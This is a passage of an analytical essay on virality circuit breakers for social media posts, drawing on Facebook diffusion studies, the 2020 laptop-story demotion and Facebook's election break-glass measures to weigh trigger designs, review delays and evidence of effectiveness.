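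They also say the trigger would have stopped the July hydroxychloroquine video within a few hours, which seems plausible. If one in 50 of its 20 million views led to an interaction, the video collected 400,000 interactions in 12 hours, and at a constant pace it would have reached 100,000 after three. But a post that gained 8,000 interactions an hour would have only 96,000 in any 12-hour period, so it could collect 960,000 over five days without setting off the brake.

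### How many of the posts would be false?

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best data for testing such triggers. Outside academics conducted the study with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta paid the research costs, but it did not pay the academics and could not block publication because of the findings. The study covers all of the approximately 1.02 billion posts by American adults, pages and groups, public or private, that at least one person reshared between 1 July 2020 and 1 February 2021.

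For privacy reasons, the academics could examine individual diffusion trees only for posts with at least 100 reshares. About 12.1 million posts reached that level. They made up 1.2% of the total but received 54.5% of the views. Facebook logs each click on the share button, so the team could see who had reshared from whom, whereas researchers using Twitter data have had to infer it.

Fact-checkers working with Meta, among them Reuters and PolitiFact, had rated about 114,000 of the 12.1 million posts (0.94%) false. If Facebook had paused every post at 100 reshares, it would have paused about 106 posts for each one rated false, and roughly 56,000 posts a day in the United States alone.

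The 0.94% is an undercount because fact-checkers never looked at most of the posts, leaving about 12 million unrated. Another 89,000 had ratings such as "partly false" or "missing context", which the study classes as misleading and excludes from the 114,000. Meta's rules also exempted politicians' own statements from fact-checking. Facebook copies a false rating to other posts with the same link or image, but a claim that nobody checked stays unrated however many people repeat it. The true share of falsehoods could be several times higher, but it can't be estimated from these data.

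The size distributions in the study's supplement show that a higher threshold would not solve the problem. The median post in the group had 215 reshares and the median post rated false had 247, so a slightly higher threshold would help a little. But only 5% of the posts rated false had more than 1,145 reshares, while 5% of all the posts had more than 2,477. A threshold of 1,145 would therefore miss 95% of the posts rated false, and they would make up a smaller share of the posts it caught than of the full 12.1 million.

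Such posts also fell far short of Goodman and Kornbluh's trigger. To reach 100,000 interactions within 12 hours, a post with 1,145 reshares would need about 86 reactions or comments for every reshare. Few false posts reached 100,000 views either. Among posts by pages, 24.4% reached that number, but only 10.6% of the false ones did. For posts by ordinary users, the figures were 8.2% and 2.7%.

These comparisons may underrate the triggers, since Facebook demoted posts once fact-checkers had rated them false, which presumably limited the spread of some of them. Labels can also limit spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of X, found that notes written by users to correct a post considerably reduced engagement with it.

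A circuit breaker for exceptional cases could also be worth having even if it misses most falsehoods. One false post in the Facebook data, a block of text about Kamala Harris's position on abortion, had 468,000 reshares. A video claiming that poll workers were handing out marker pens to invalidate ballots had 115,000. Stopping a few posts like these early might do more than stopping thousands of less popular ones, provided reviewers could pick them out from the much larger number of harmless popular posts.

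Could software pick them out? The suspicion pause that Simpson and Conner proposed depends on this. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and a platform runs it on the 12.1 million posts. The share of flagged posts that are false is

(0.80 × 0.0094) ÷ (0.80 × 0.0094 + 0.05 × 0.9906) = about 13%.

The classifier would correctly flag about 91,000 posts and wrongly flag about 599,000. Reviewers would get around 3,200 posts a day, a great improvement on 56,000, and about 420 of them would be false. But nearly seven posts would still be paused by mistake for each false one caught.

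The classifier is hypothetical, but its error rates are not especially pessimistic. According to the study's supplement, Meta's software for recognising political posts in English found 82% of them, and 83% of the posts it flagged were political. If a quarter of the test posts were political, about the proportion among the large posts, the software wrongly flagged nearly 6% of the rest. Most of its flags were correct because political posts are common, but similar error rates would make most flags wrong if the target were rare.

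The result therefore depends on how many false posts the measurement missed. If 5% of posts were actually false, about 46% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. At the measured rate of 0.94%, the classifier would have to reduce the share of posts it wrongly flags, among those that aren't false, from 5% to about 0.8% for half of its flags to be correct.

### Slow and deep, or fast and deep?

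A trigger might still work if falsehoods spread in a recognisable way. The best-known evidence is from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). *The spread of true and false news online* analysed about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, spread by some three million people and classified using the verdicts of six fact-checking organisations. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 successive retweets. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after allowing for the size and activity of the accounts that posted them.

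González-Bailón and colleagues found that false posts on Facebook also travelled through deeper chains, but collected reshares more slowly than other posts. Their supplement gives a median depth of 11 for false posts and 5 for all large posts. At the widest level of the tree, the median false post had 53 reshares, compared with 125 for posts in general. These differences remained when the team compared only posts with the same number of reshares. They also report that false posts gained depth about twice as fast, even while their total reshares grew slowly.

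Much of this probably reflects who was posting. Ordinary users started 89% of the trees rated false. The average user had about 500 friends and the average page about 18,000 followers, so a user's post usually has to be reshared many times to reach as many people as a page's post reaches at once. Whatever the content, the median depth was 9 for users' posts and 4 for pages' posts.

González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's penalties made the pattern stronger. Facebook showed later posts to fewer people if they came from a page with two false ratings in 90 days, or a group with three. Users faced no comparable penalty, so falsehoods could keep spreading from friend to friend. The explanation is reasonable, but it is unproven because the policy stayed the same throughout the study. Facebook extended the penalties to users in 2021, and the researchers suggest checking whether false posts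 then stopped spreading so deeply.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, re-examined the Twitter data and offered another explanation. Bigger cascades tend to be deeper and wider, so if false stories attract more retweets, they will differ on every other measure too. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) quotes them as saying that the differences in timing almost disappeared too. In their view, false news spreads much as true news does but is more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

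On Facebook, the main comparison was between false posts and everything else people shared, and the false posts were deeper even at equal size. This need not contradict the Twitter results, because the researchers there compared false rumours with rumours that fact-checkers had confirmed. The Facebook supplement has a comparison closer to the one on Twitter, between false posts and about 2,200 that fact-checkers had rated true. At equal size the trees looked alike, with a median depth of 10 for the false posts and 11 for the true ones, which agrees well with Juul and Ugander.

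Deep chains seem typical of the disputed claims that ordinary people pass on and fact-checkers look into, whether or not the claims are true. The evidence is thin, because the sample of 2,200 is small and fact-checkers do not choose posts at random.

The Facebook findings weigh against triggers based on speed, because a speed limit there would have stopped mainly posts from popular pages, while the typical falsehood spread too slowly to reach it. Vosoughi and colleagues show that false rumours tend to spread faster than true ones, but this supports a speed limit less than it seems to. A platform needs to know how likely a fast post is to be false, and most fast posts aren't rumours. None of this contradicts Goodman and Kornbluh, who wanted to give reviewers time and never claimed that speed is a sign of falsehood.

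Depth identifies false posts somewhat better. At least 5% of the 12.1 million posts, or about 600,000, had chains of 18 or more reshares. The posts rated false had a median depth of 11, so at most half of them, or 57,000, had chains that long. So at most about 9% of the posts that a trigger at a depth of 18 would stop were rated false. That share could be well above the 0.94% among all posts, but it is still a small minority. Such a trigger would also mostly stop posts by private individuals, because posts by pages rarely form chains of that length.

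Studies of other data give little reason to expect a universal pattern. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found higher structural virality for false news than for true news on Weibo, a Chinese platform, though one of its examples of false news, with about 600 posts in its tree, spread as a pure broadcast. In *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (2026), by contrast, altering a diffusion tree step by step to raise its structural virality made it look more like the trees of real news.

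How the trees are reconstructed also matters. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) found that the distribution of structural virality changed significantly with the assumptions used to decide who had reshared from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues had to make such assumptions because Twitter's data linked each retweet only to the original tweet. A platform has better records, but even those can be misleading. If someone sees a post because a friend reshared it, then clicks through and reshares the original, the log records a direct reshare and omits the friend's role.

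### Getting round a trigger, or setting it off on purpose

Organisers who wanted to avoid a depth trigger could exploit that quirk by asking supporters to reshare only from the original post, which would keep the tree one level deep however many people took part. *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* also shows that an algorithm can alter a tree until a classifier rates it as more like real news. The researchers did this to illustrate how the two kinds of tree differ, but somebody who controls many accounts could arrange their reshares to mislead a classifier in the same way.

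Staying below a count is even easier. If twenty copies of a video get 6,000 interactions each, they have 120,000 in total, but none comes near Goodman and Kornbluh's threshold. In the Facebook study, a user who copied and pasted a post instead of clicking the share button started a new tree, so the count would start again from zero, as with *Plandemic*.

The obvious remedy is to add up the interactions of all the copies. Facebook already matched posts to apply its fact-check ratings to copies, so it had at least some of the tools. Matching text is harder, because people can reword it. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) shows one approach in its analysis of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. It treats posts by different agents as one cascade if they share a phrase of two to five words, and it takes the earliest as the source. This can link posts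 that nobody formally reshared, but a two-word phrase could also link unrelated posts. A platform that matched posts this loosely might pause a correction along with the falsehood it quotes.

An account can evade a trigger based on usual reach in a different way, by inflating its usual reach. CrowdTangle's formula gives some protection because it drops the top quarter of an account's last 100 posts before averaging, so a few inflated posts barely change the average. But an account that bought interactions for most of its posts would still raise its benchmark, and could then publish a far more popular post without setting off the trigger.

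Attackers could use the same fake interactions to restrict someone else's post. Suppose a campaign's post has 60,000 interactions after ten hours. An opponent who adds 40,000 more in the next two hours trips the 100,000 trigger, and the platform blocks resharing while it reviews a post that broke no rule. Hostile comments count toward the trigger as much as friendly ones.

Triggers based on usual reach would be far easier to attack. The person in the small town normally gets about 20 interactions, so if the brake starts at ten times the usual number, 200 interactions are enough to set it off. A high minimum count would protect small accounts from this, but it would also exempt them from the brake until their posts had already spread widely.

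This danger is still mostly hypothetical. An attacker needs a brake that responds to counts and some idea of the threshold, and platforms have published few such rules. Facebook's emergency circuit breaker of October 2020 slowed links to unfamiliar websites that might carry misinformation, so inflating the numbers on an ordinary text post would presumably not have triggered it. (It would also have missed most false posts by users, which usually contained no link.)

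Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots sped up the spread of true and false news equally. Removing bots from the count would therefore not make speed a better sign of falsehood, though it would make the trigger harder to abuse. AI agents are likely to make bots harder to filter out. Repeated text often exposed older bots, but agents can each write a different, relevant comment. The MoltBook analysis measures how phrases and behaviour spread among agents on their own network, so it can't show how well they would pass as people on Facebook.

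Platforms could count only interactions from accounts with some history, or give new accounts less weight. But genuine users also open accounts during a crisis, and attackers can prepare accounts months ahead. A milder restriction would reduce the incentive to trigger it deliberately, because an opponent gains less from a limit on recommendations than from a complete block on resharing.

Platforms can also defend a threshold by keeping it secret. Meta refused to give the academics more details of its emergency measures, citing "adversarial risks" and a concern that the measures would work less well in future if people knew more about them. A hidden threshold is harder to stop just short of, but a patient attacker could find it by posting test messages and watching where they stall. A platform could instead publish a range, say 80,000 to 120,000 interactions, and pick a threshold within it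 at random for each post. That would make it harder to stay just below the threshold, but someone trying to trigger the restriction on a rival's post could buy enough interactions to pass 120,000.

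## What happens to a post between the trigger and its release

Suppose the rumour in the small town is true, and the person who posted that the factory is closing works there. When the post crosses a platform's threshold, the circuit breaker limits its spread. How many people then hear the news depends on what the platform restricts, who checks the claim, how long the check takes and what happens if nobody checks it. Goodman and Kornbluh gave a figure for their trigger but left the review open-ended.

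### From the restriction to the verdict

Stopping recommendations would keep the post from strangers but not from the employee's followers. Blocking reshares would limit it to the employee's own page and any feeds where the algorithm still showed it.

Some posts that should reach this stage never do. New_ Public describes a man who livestreamed his drive to Washington in August 2021 and then threatened to set off a bomb outside the Capitol. He was live on Facebook for five hours before moderators ended the broadcast, although the company had been using its viral content review system for about a year.

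The employee may not find out about the restriction. A Facebook spokesperson told Roberts in 2020 that, in most cases, few people would notice when the company used the system. TikTok's stated policy is more open. The company says in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) that it tells users when it has made a video ineligible for recommendation and lets them appeal. Without a notice, the employee sees only that the numbers have stopped rising, which also happens when people lose interest, and so doesn't know to send the reviewers a copy of the redundancy letter.

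The post then joins a queue for review. The Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants*, a ruling by the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes a post that fact-checkers never reviewed. In March 2025, after the arrest of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, a Facebook user posted footage of a protest in Serbia, with added chants of "Duterte!" that made it seem to show his supporters in the Netherlands. Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation. The company temporarily showed it lower in feeds outside the United States and queued it for its fact-checkers. The video got about 100,000 views.

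Three Philippine fact-checking organisations rated some similar videos false, but they had too many posts to review and never rated this one. Meta could have marked it as urgent or put it in a separate list for major events, but did neither. When a user reported a reshared copy, Meta closed the report without prioritising it for human review. The user appealed, and a reviewer left the post up. After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta queued the post for fact-checking again, but the fact-checkers still did not rate it.

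Posts drop out of this queue after seven days if no fact-checker picks them. Meta says this is because a post gets most of its views in its first few days. That makes it sensible not to spend time on old posts, but it also means that a limit lasting several days can reduce a post's reach nearly as much as a permanent one.

Some users' posts are less likely to be reviewed than others'. In an earlier Oversight Board case, Meta wrongly removed a news post and nobody reviewed the decision, partly because the company had too few Urdu-speaking reviewers in mid-2022. Its software had also given the post a lower priority score than others in the queue. Meta restored the post only after the Board chose the case.

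Reaching a reviewer doesn't guarantee a good decision. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok penalised a video the British fact-checking charity had made about false claims, then rejected its appeal without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact could not tell whether a person had ever watched the video. TikTok reinstated it after the charity complained publicly, and by April 2026 had blamed a moderation error. The factory employee would probably find it harder to get public attention.

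A reviewer can release the post, demote it or remove it. If no reviewer decides, the platform can either release the post after a time limit or hold it until someone approves it. A time limit lets through hoaxes that arrive when reviewers are busiest. Holding posts stops those hoaxes, but any backlog then suppresses harmless posts too. Platforms have a reason to prefer holding posts, because a hoax they released may make the news, while hardly anyone hears about the harmless posts they held.

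### What a delay costs

The cost of a hold depends on how quickly people lose interest. Suppose that interest in a post is highest at publication and halves every h hours. If a hold starts s hours after publication and ends at e hours, the share of the total potential audience that falls within it is

2^(−s/h) − 2^(−e/h)

A post with a half-life of 12 hours still has 84% of its audience to come at hour 3 and 59% at hour 9. A hold between those times therefore loses about 25% of the audience, even if reviewers clear the post. A 24-hour hold that starts at hour 3 loses about 63%. The table gives the loss for other holds that start at hour 3.

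| Length of hold | Interest halves every 6 hours | Every 12 hours | Every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 6 hours | 35% | 25% | 8% |
| 24 hours | 66% | 63% | 28% |
| 7 days | 71% | 84% | 87% |

(The bottom row may look odd. A week's hold costs slow stories more because fewer people have seen them by hour 3.)

The calculation assumes that the hold stops all views and that nobody who misses the post comes back to it. The post would lose fewer views if the brake applied only to recommendations, because followers could still see it, or if people later went looking for the story. But real posts often take a while to get going. If the factory post is still gaining speed at hour 3, more of its audience is still to come than the model assumes.

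Lost reshares would add to the loss. People who don't see the post during the hold can't pass it on, so some of their friends won't see it afterwards either. If every ten missed views would have led to three more after the hold, the loss from a six-hour hold would rise from 25% to about 32%.

If moderators remove a hoax at hour 9, about 41% of its potential audience has already seen it. A hold from hour 3 reduces that to 16%, so it prevents a quarter of the potential views, the same share that an accurate post would lose if held. The hypothetical classifier applied to the Facebook data would hold nearly seven other posts for each false one. If the posts have similar-sized audiences, the hold is worthwhile only if a view of the false post does about seven times as much harm as a view of one of the others does good. That seems plausible for a fake cure but rather doubtful for a misattributed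 quotation.

### Facebook, Twitter and the laptop story

The best-documented hold on a single story began on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election. The New York Post had published an article, based on files from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, alleging that he had traded on access to his father Joe, the Democratic candidate. Facebook announced it was reducing the story's distribution while fact-checkers looked into it.

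Roberts called this the first prominent use of the viral content review system, and New_ Public later wrote that the system had caught the link before it could go viral. Facebook's internal messages contradict this. Joel Kaplan, a vice president for public policy, wrote to Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs: "The demotion was NOT automatic (we manually demoted it)". The message appears in *Election Interference* (2024), a report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The report makes a political case that the FBI had primed the platforms to suppress the story, but the messages it quotes are valuable evidence regardless.

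The Post published the article at 5 a.m. By 8:37 Facebook employees were telling one another that it looked like the leak they had been expecting, since the FBI had warned for months about a Russian operation to publish hacked documents. At 10:40 they were contacting fact-checkers and demoting the story by 50%, with the demotion set to last seven days. One employee admitted that there was nowhere near enough evidence of a foreign operation. Because Facebook had no evidence of a hack, it relied on its general misinformation rules instead of its rules for hacked material.

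The most famous example of a virality circuit breaker wasn't strictly one, because people decided to limit the story and no measure of spread triggered the decision. It still shows what happens after the trigger, because Facebook restricted the story before anyone had found anything wrong with it and then waited for a verdict.

No fact-checker seems to have reached a verdict. On the first day, an FBI official told Facebook that the bureau had the laptop as part of a criminal matter. This made a Russian forgery less likely, but didn't settle whether the allegations were true. Clegg later testified that some people suggested ending the demotion after five or six days, especially as no fact-checker had found fault with the story. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, argued for the full seven days because the company had already decided on that. Facebook lifted the demotion on 21 October.

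Internal politics also helped keep the default in place. Kaplan called the company's handling of the story "outrageous" but warned that reversing the demotion would probably leak. Clegg agreed that reversing it would "create more headaches than it's worth". He also said that Facebook's decisions could affect how a Biden administration viewed the company. The House Judiciary Committee treats this as a motive. The message shows that Clegg was thinking about this, but not that it determined the decision.

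Kaplan also complained that Facebook had not slowed another story that relied on leaked documents, a New York Times report on Donald Trump's tax returns. An automatic trigger would have addressed this complaint better than a manual one, since it would have caught both stories if both had spread fast enough.

Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2022 that people could still read and share the Post's story, and that the drop in its distribution was "meaningful", but he couldn't give a percentage, The Daily Signal reported. If interest had halved every 12 hours and the demotion had cut views by half, the story would have lost about 36% of its audience. Both assumptions may be wrong, because the row over the restriction helped to keep the story in the news, and a 50% demotion need not halve a post's views.

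The committee counted more than 30 million Americans who voted during those seven days. Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have seen the story, or whether it would have changed any votes. But the release on 21 October was too late for anyone who had already voted.

In an August letter signed by Zuckerberg, Meta (2024) told the committee that the reporting had not been Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story". Meta also said that it no longer demotes posts in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers.

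Twitter went further than Facebook. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, found the evidence ambiguous and advised only that Twitter stop recommending the story, close to what Simpson and Conner had proposed two months earlier. But a more senior executive decided that the story broke the company's rules on hacked materials. Twitter then stopped users from posting the link or sending it in private messages. Fortune (2020) reported that it also blocked links already posted and warned people who clicked on them that the link might be unsafe.

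Twitter abandoned the block within two days. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said "straight blocking of URLs was wrong". On Thursday night the company still defended its ban on the original article, saying the article contained private information. By Friday it had lifted that ban too, on the grounds that the information was now widely available, according to Reuters' *Twitter backtracks, allows users to post previously blocked NY Post article* (2020).

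Twitter kept the Post's account locked until 30 October, two weeks after it had let everyone else share the story, because it did not normally overturn decisions made under rules it had since changed. Axios' *Twitter unlocks New York Post's account* (2020) quotes the company's announcement that it would now allow appeals in such cases.

Facebook's restriction was much milder than Twitter's block on the link, but it lasted more than three times as long. A mild restriction may last longer because fewer people feel its effects and demand an end to it. One case isn't enough to establish that, though, and Facebook's standard seven-day period may explain the difference by itself.

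### Brakes in use today

Snapchat probably has the closest thing to Goodman's review pause in regular use. In Spotlight, the app's feed of public videos, software checks each video before it gets any distribution. A human moderator must then approve it before it can reach a large audience, according to Snap (2023), so the default is to hold the video. Snap doesn't say how many views trigger the human check or how long a video waits for it.

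TikTok's software may also send videos with many views to moderators, who check them again against the company's rules. TikTok does not say how many views trigger this or whether a video keeps spreading while it waits. If videos do keep spreading, popularity triggers a review but no limit on distribution.

Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published an outline of its system in March 2025. This followed a three-month government campaign against problems such as filter bubbles, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). According to a report on ganhuoku.cn, a Chinese website, Douyin assesses every post, and does so more often and by stricter standards as the post gets more traffic. A joke that is acceptable at 1,000 views might therefore fail at a million.

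Douyin also asks its users to review videos. Global Neighbours' *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears* recounts how a journalist became a "community reviewer" by verifying their identity and passing a multiple-choice test on the rules. The journalist then received 20 short videos a day and had to say whether Douyin should recommend each one. The dashboard showed 5.96 million reviewers. Most of the videos were borderline and of poor quality, so the reviewers mainly judged taste and compliance with the rules, rather than truth.

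WhatsApp's one-chat limit on much-forwarded messages involves no review, and the company couldn't check the content because messages are encrypted. Users don't have to wait for a review or risk a wrong decision, but the limit is never lifted, so an accurate flood warning stays as hard to forward as a hoax. Users can still forward the message to one chat after another.

Meta's limits on fast-spreading posts now differ by country. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with community notes, which users write and rate (Botros, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg takes a cue from Elon Musk*). Elsewhere it has kept the fact-checkers and still demotes posts on suspicion. That is why Meta demoted the Duterte video for users in Manila but not in Chicago.

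Some restrictions remain in both places. Meta's guidelines still provide for demoting a post when software finds with fair confidence that it breaks a rule, but the confidence level is too low for removal. Meta can change the required level in a crisis. Meta also has a "High-Risk" label for altered media that might seriously mislead the public. The label does not reduce a post's reach, but people who try to reshare the post see a warning first. Meta uses the label sparingly, and only when staff escalate a post. Nobody had escalated the Duterte video, which the Oversight Board thought should have had the label.

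### Can review be fast enough?

In 2024, over 96% of the content that TikTok's automated systems removed for breaking its rules came down before anyone had viewed it. A post doesn't need to be held if the check finishes before anyone views it. But the figure excludes rule-breaking posts that the software missed, and TikTok reserves automatic removal for the clearest violations, such as nudity. For misinformation, people still have to decide whether claims are true, but TikTok's newer AI models pick out the claims in a video so that moderators can assess them more quickly or send them to fact-checkers.

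AI could shorten a hold most when someone has already debunked the claim. Meta's software for matching copies missed the Duterte video because this version had a patriotic song in the background. A system that compared the claims in the videos, instead of the images and sound, might have matched it in seconds. The Oversight Board recommended a separate queue for posts that resemble ones already checked, where a person would at least look at them. It did not simply ask for looser matching, because that could also catch videos that criticise or debunk the original. Full Fact's experience suggests that this worry is reasonable.

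New claims are harder to check. On the morning of 14 October 2020, Facebook could not have learned where the laptop came from by reading the Post's article faster. The FBI knew but would say very little. In the factory example, a model can search everything published about the company, but if management hasn't announced the closure, someone has to ask management and wait for a reply. Waiting for evidence may take longer than any reasonable hold.

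Crowd-written notes add a further delay. On X, someone has to write a note, and contributors who usually disagree have to find it and rate it helpful before it appears publicly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a 2025 study of X, found that notes cut reposts by nearly half once they appeared, but by little more than a tenth over a post's whole life, evidently because most of the reposting had already happened. For a post with a 12-hour half-life, a note that takes a day to appear misses three quarters of the audience.

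If a hold began at hour 3 and lasted until such a note appeared at hour 24, an accurate post would lose about 59% of its audience. Many accurate posts would never get a note to end the hold, because they contain nothing to correct. Notes are therefore more useful as labels on posts that are already circulating. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reported that Meta was looking at expanding its version of the system.

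A short hold with automatic release looks more practical. With a 12-hour half-life, a one-hour hold starting at hour 3 loses a post about 5% of its audience. In that hour, software can look for an earlier debunking and a moderator can read the post. If neither finds a problem, the hold ends automatically. The factory employee would lose few readers under this rule, but the rule would also do little to limit the spread of a new and convincing lie.

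## What Facebook's emergency measures of 2020 did to the spread of posts

Facebook ran what it called the virality circuit breaker from 9 October to 10 December 2020, before and after the US presidential election. It was one of 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes the company had prepared in case the election overwhelmed its normal moderation. False posts spread far less around the election than in the summer, but it is much harder to tell how much the circuit breaker contributed to that.

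### What Facebook changed

Facebook said it was concerned that a sudden spike in activity could overwhelm its usual systems. Its response included limiting the distribution of live videos that its software linked to the election, and automatically removing some posts with a lower estimated probability of breaking a rule than it usually required (Rosen, 2021, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*).

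Facebook has not published a full list of its emergency measures. Much of what is known comes from a 122-page draft by investigators for the House committee on the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. The committee did not publish the draft, but the Washington Post put it online in January 2023 (Hendrix 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*). González-Bailón and colleagues combined the draft with press reports and Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code* to make a timeline. The table shows some of the measures.

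| Measure | Started | Stopped | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations for groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Kept | – |
| Virality circuit breaker | 9 October | 10 December | No restart listed |
| Limit of 100 group invitations per user | 15 October | By mid-December | No restart listed |
| Freeze on comments in groups with much hateful or violent comment | 21 October | 1 December | 6–29 January |
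| Demotion of posts matching keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | 6–30 January, for new rumours |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false claims | 5 November | 3 December | 14–29 January |
| Demotion of low-quality news publishers and a boost for better ones | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January–16 February |

The circuit breaker was supposed to stop the feed from boosting the suspect links to unfamiliar websites mentioned earlier. Facebook started with a "100x" threshold and lowered it to "25x" on 23 October, 11 days before the election. No public document defines the baseline for these multiples. If it was the normal spread of a comparable link, the change made the circuit breaker respond to much smaller surges. Facebook weakened the circuit breaker in steps from 1 December until it stopped completely on 10 December, which probably explains why Horwitz's book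 gives 1 December as the end date. John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, had wanted to make it permanent.

This brake is closest to the suspicion pause among the four designs described earlier, because it applied only when a link surged and came from a doubtful source. But there is no public evidence that anyone reviewed the links afterwards. It is also unclear how the brake related to the viral content review system that Facebook had tested that summer.

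Another measure, in force by 5 November, reduced the distribution of posts that people were resharing in long chains. It was much like the depth trigger discussed earlier, and it would have applied to posts without links, which the circuit breaker did not cover. So at least two of the measures restricted posts because of how they spread, though only one was called a circuit breaker.

It remains uncertain how many measures Facebook took and when it ended them. Horwitz counts 64 measures instead of 63. According to the House draft, Facebook switched off at least 34 of them after 8 December, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported, from an internal spreadsheet, that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 after the election. Rosen writes that the company left many in place until the inauguration on 20 January. These statements could all be true if the sources count partial changes differently.

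Facebook's reasons for switching the measures off are also disputed. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, said that Facebook wanted "to prioritize growth over safety". Rosen says that warning signs, such as the number of posts that users reported, had returned to earlier levels. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, former committee investigators write that they found little direct evidence of a financial motive in the context of the election. They say that people inside the companies who pushed for bold action more often met political resistance.

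### Before, during and after

González-Bailón and colleagues counted how many of each day's new Facebook posts went on to collect at least 100 reshares. Between 1 July and 1 December, that number fell by about 30%. It fell by about 70% for political posts and about 90% for posts that fact-checkers rated false. Daily views of these false posts dropped from about 50 million at the start of July to almost none just before the election.

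These are striking falls, but much of the decline came before the circuit breaker existed. The number of large false posts fell steadily from July, three months before the first period that the researchers class as intensive. They consider it unlikely that the public lost interest in politics during such a hotly contested campaign. They think it more likely that Facebook gradually tightened its moderation as the election approached and that the break-glass measures accelerated this. They compare the problem to asking whether a man pushed off a skyscraper would otherwise still be alive, which nobody needs a randomized trial to answer. The comparison is weaker here because the decline had already begun before the intensive measures.

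On 19 August 2020, Facebook removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts linked to QAnon and to militias. By the end of September it had stopped boosting certain groups in the feed and limited mass invitations. Its own analysts credited the demotion of repeat offenders, which began in late September, with cutting views of misinformation in political groups by roughly 42%. But they noted that misinformation's share of all views in groups had stayed flat. People must therefore have been seeing fewer group posts of every kind, so the 42% drop can't all come from a more accurate mix of posts.

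Measuring the fall from July 2020 may also exaggerate it. July came soon after the murder of George Floyd, when protests and arguments about them filled social media, and Facebook's classifier counted posts about racism and activism as political. The hydroxychloroquine video also spread that month. A decline would have been likely even if Facebook had changed nothing, though probably not one of 90%.

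Counting posts rated false has a further problem. Facebook chose which posts to show fact-checkers partly by signals that probably reflect reach. If a demotion limited a false post's reach, fact-checkers were less likely to see it and rate it false, so it could be missing from the count. Part of the 90% fall could therefore be due to less fact-checking.

The average sizes of the large posts allow a comparison between periods. The figures are reshares per post, among posts with at least 100.

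| Period | Emergency measures | All posts | Political posts | Posts rated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July–8 October | Few | 951 | 735 | 770 |
| 9 October–10 December | Many | 928 | 674 | 495 |
| 11–31 December | Few | 885 | 583 | 572 |
| 1–31 January | Many | 798 | 645 | 534 |

False posts followed the pattern one would expect if the measures worked. Their average size fell by 36% in the first intensive period, rose by 16% when Facebook relaxed the measures in December and fell by 7% when it brought some of them back in January. Political posts instead kept getting smaller in December and grew in January. The average for all posts declined throughout, but the median stayed near 215, so the change came mainly from the very largest posts.

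The January averages are too low because data collection ended on 1 February, when many recent posts were still gaining reshares. The researchers also start the second intensive period on 1 January, although Facebook did not begin to restore the measures until 6 January. Their supplement shows a spike in false posts a few days before the attack. They therefore count this spike as part of an intensive period, even though most of the measures were still off.

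Averages among large posts can also mislead because a brake can change which posts are included. Suppose three false posts would have reached 120, 200 and 2,000 reshares, and a brake cuts each by a quarter. The smallest ends at 90, which drops it below the cutoff for inclusion in the data. The other two end at 150 and 1,500, so the average rises from 773 to 825 even though every post spread less. Counts of large posts don't have this flaw, which makes changes in their number better evidence than changes in their average size.

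González-Bailón and colleagues describe a roughly tenfold increase in large false posts in early and mid-December, just after Facebook had withdrawn many of the measures. They regard December as an odd time for such a rise, and it is probably the study's best evidence that the measures had been limiting the spread of false posts. But other events that month may also have contributed. Donald Trump's supporters were still contesting the election result, and held a violent demonstration in Washington on 12 December. On 19 December Trump announced the protest planned for 6 January. The first Covid vaccinations also began that month, and became another subject of rumours.

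However, views of false posts spiked on 4 November, the day after the election, although the circuit breaker had been running for almost four weeks and was at its lower threshold. The researchers suggest that the measures either were poorly suited to the new falsehoods or couldn't keep up with the number of them. The first explanation seems quite likely for the circuit breaker, because it acted on links and most false posts had none.

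Horwitz reports that a Facebook tool for deleting or restricting the most prominent rule-breaking posts failed in early November. By the time engineers noticed in mid-January, it had let through 3,100 highly viral posts. The failure overlapped with about half of the first intensive period, so comparing the periods measures the effect of the broken tool as well as that of the emergency measures.

### The argument over a missing 24%

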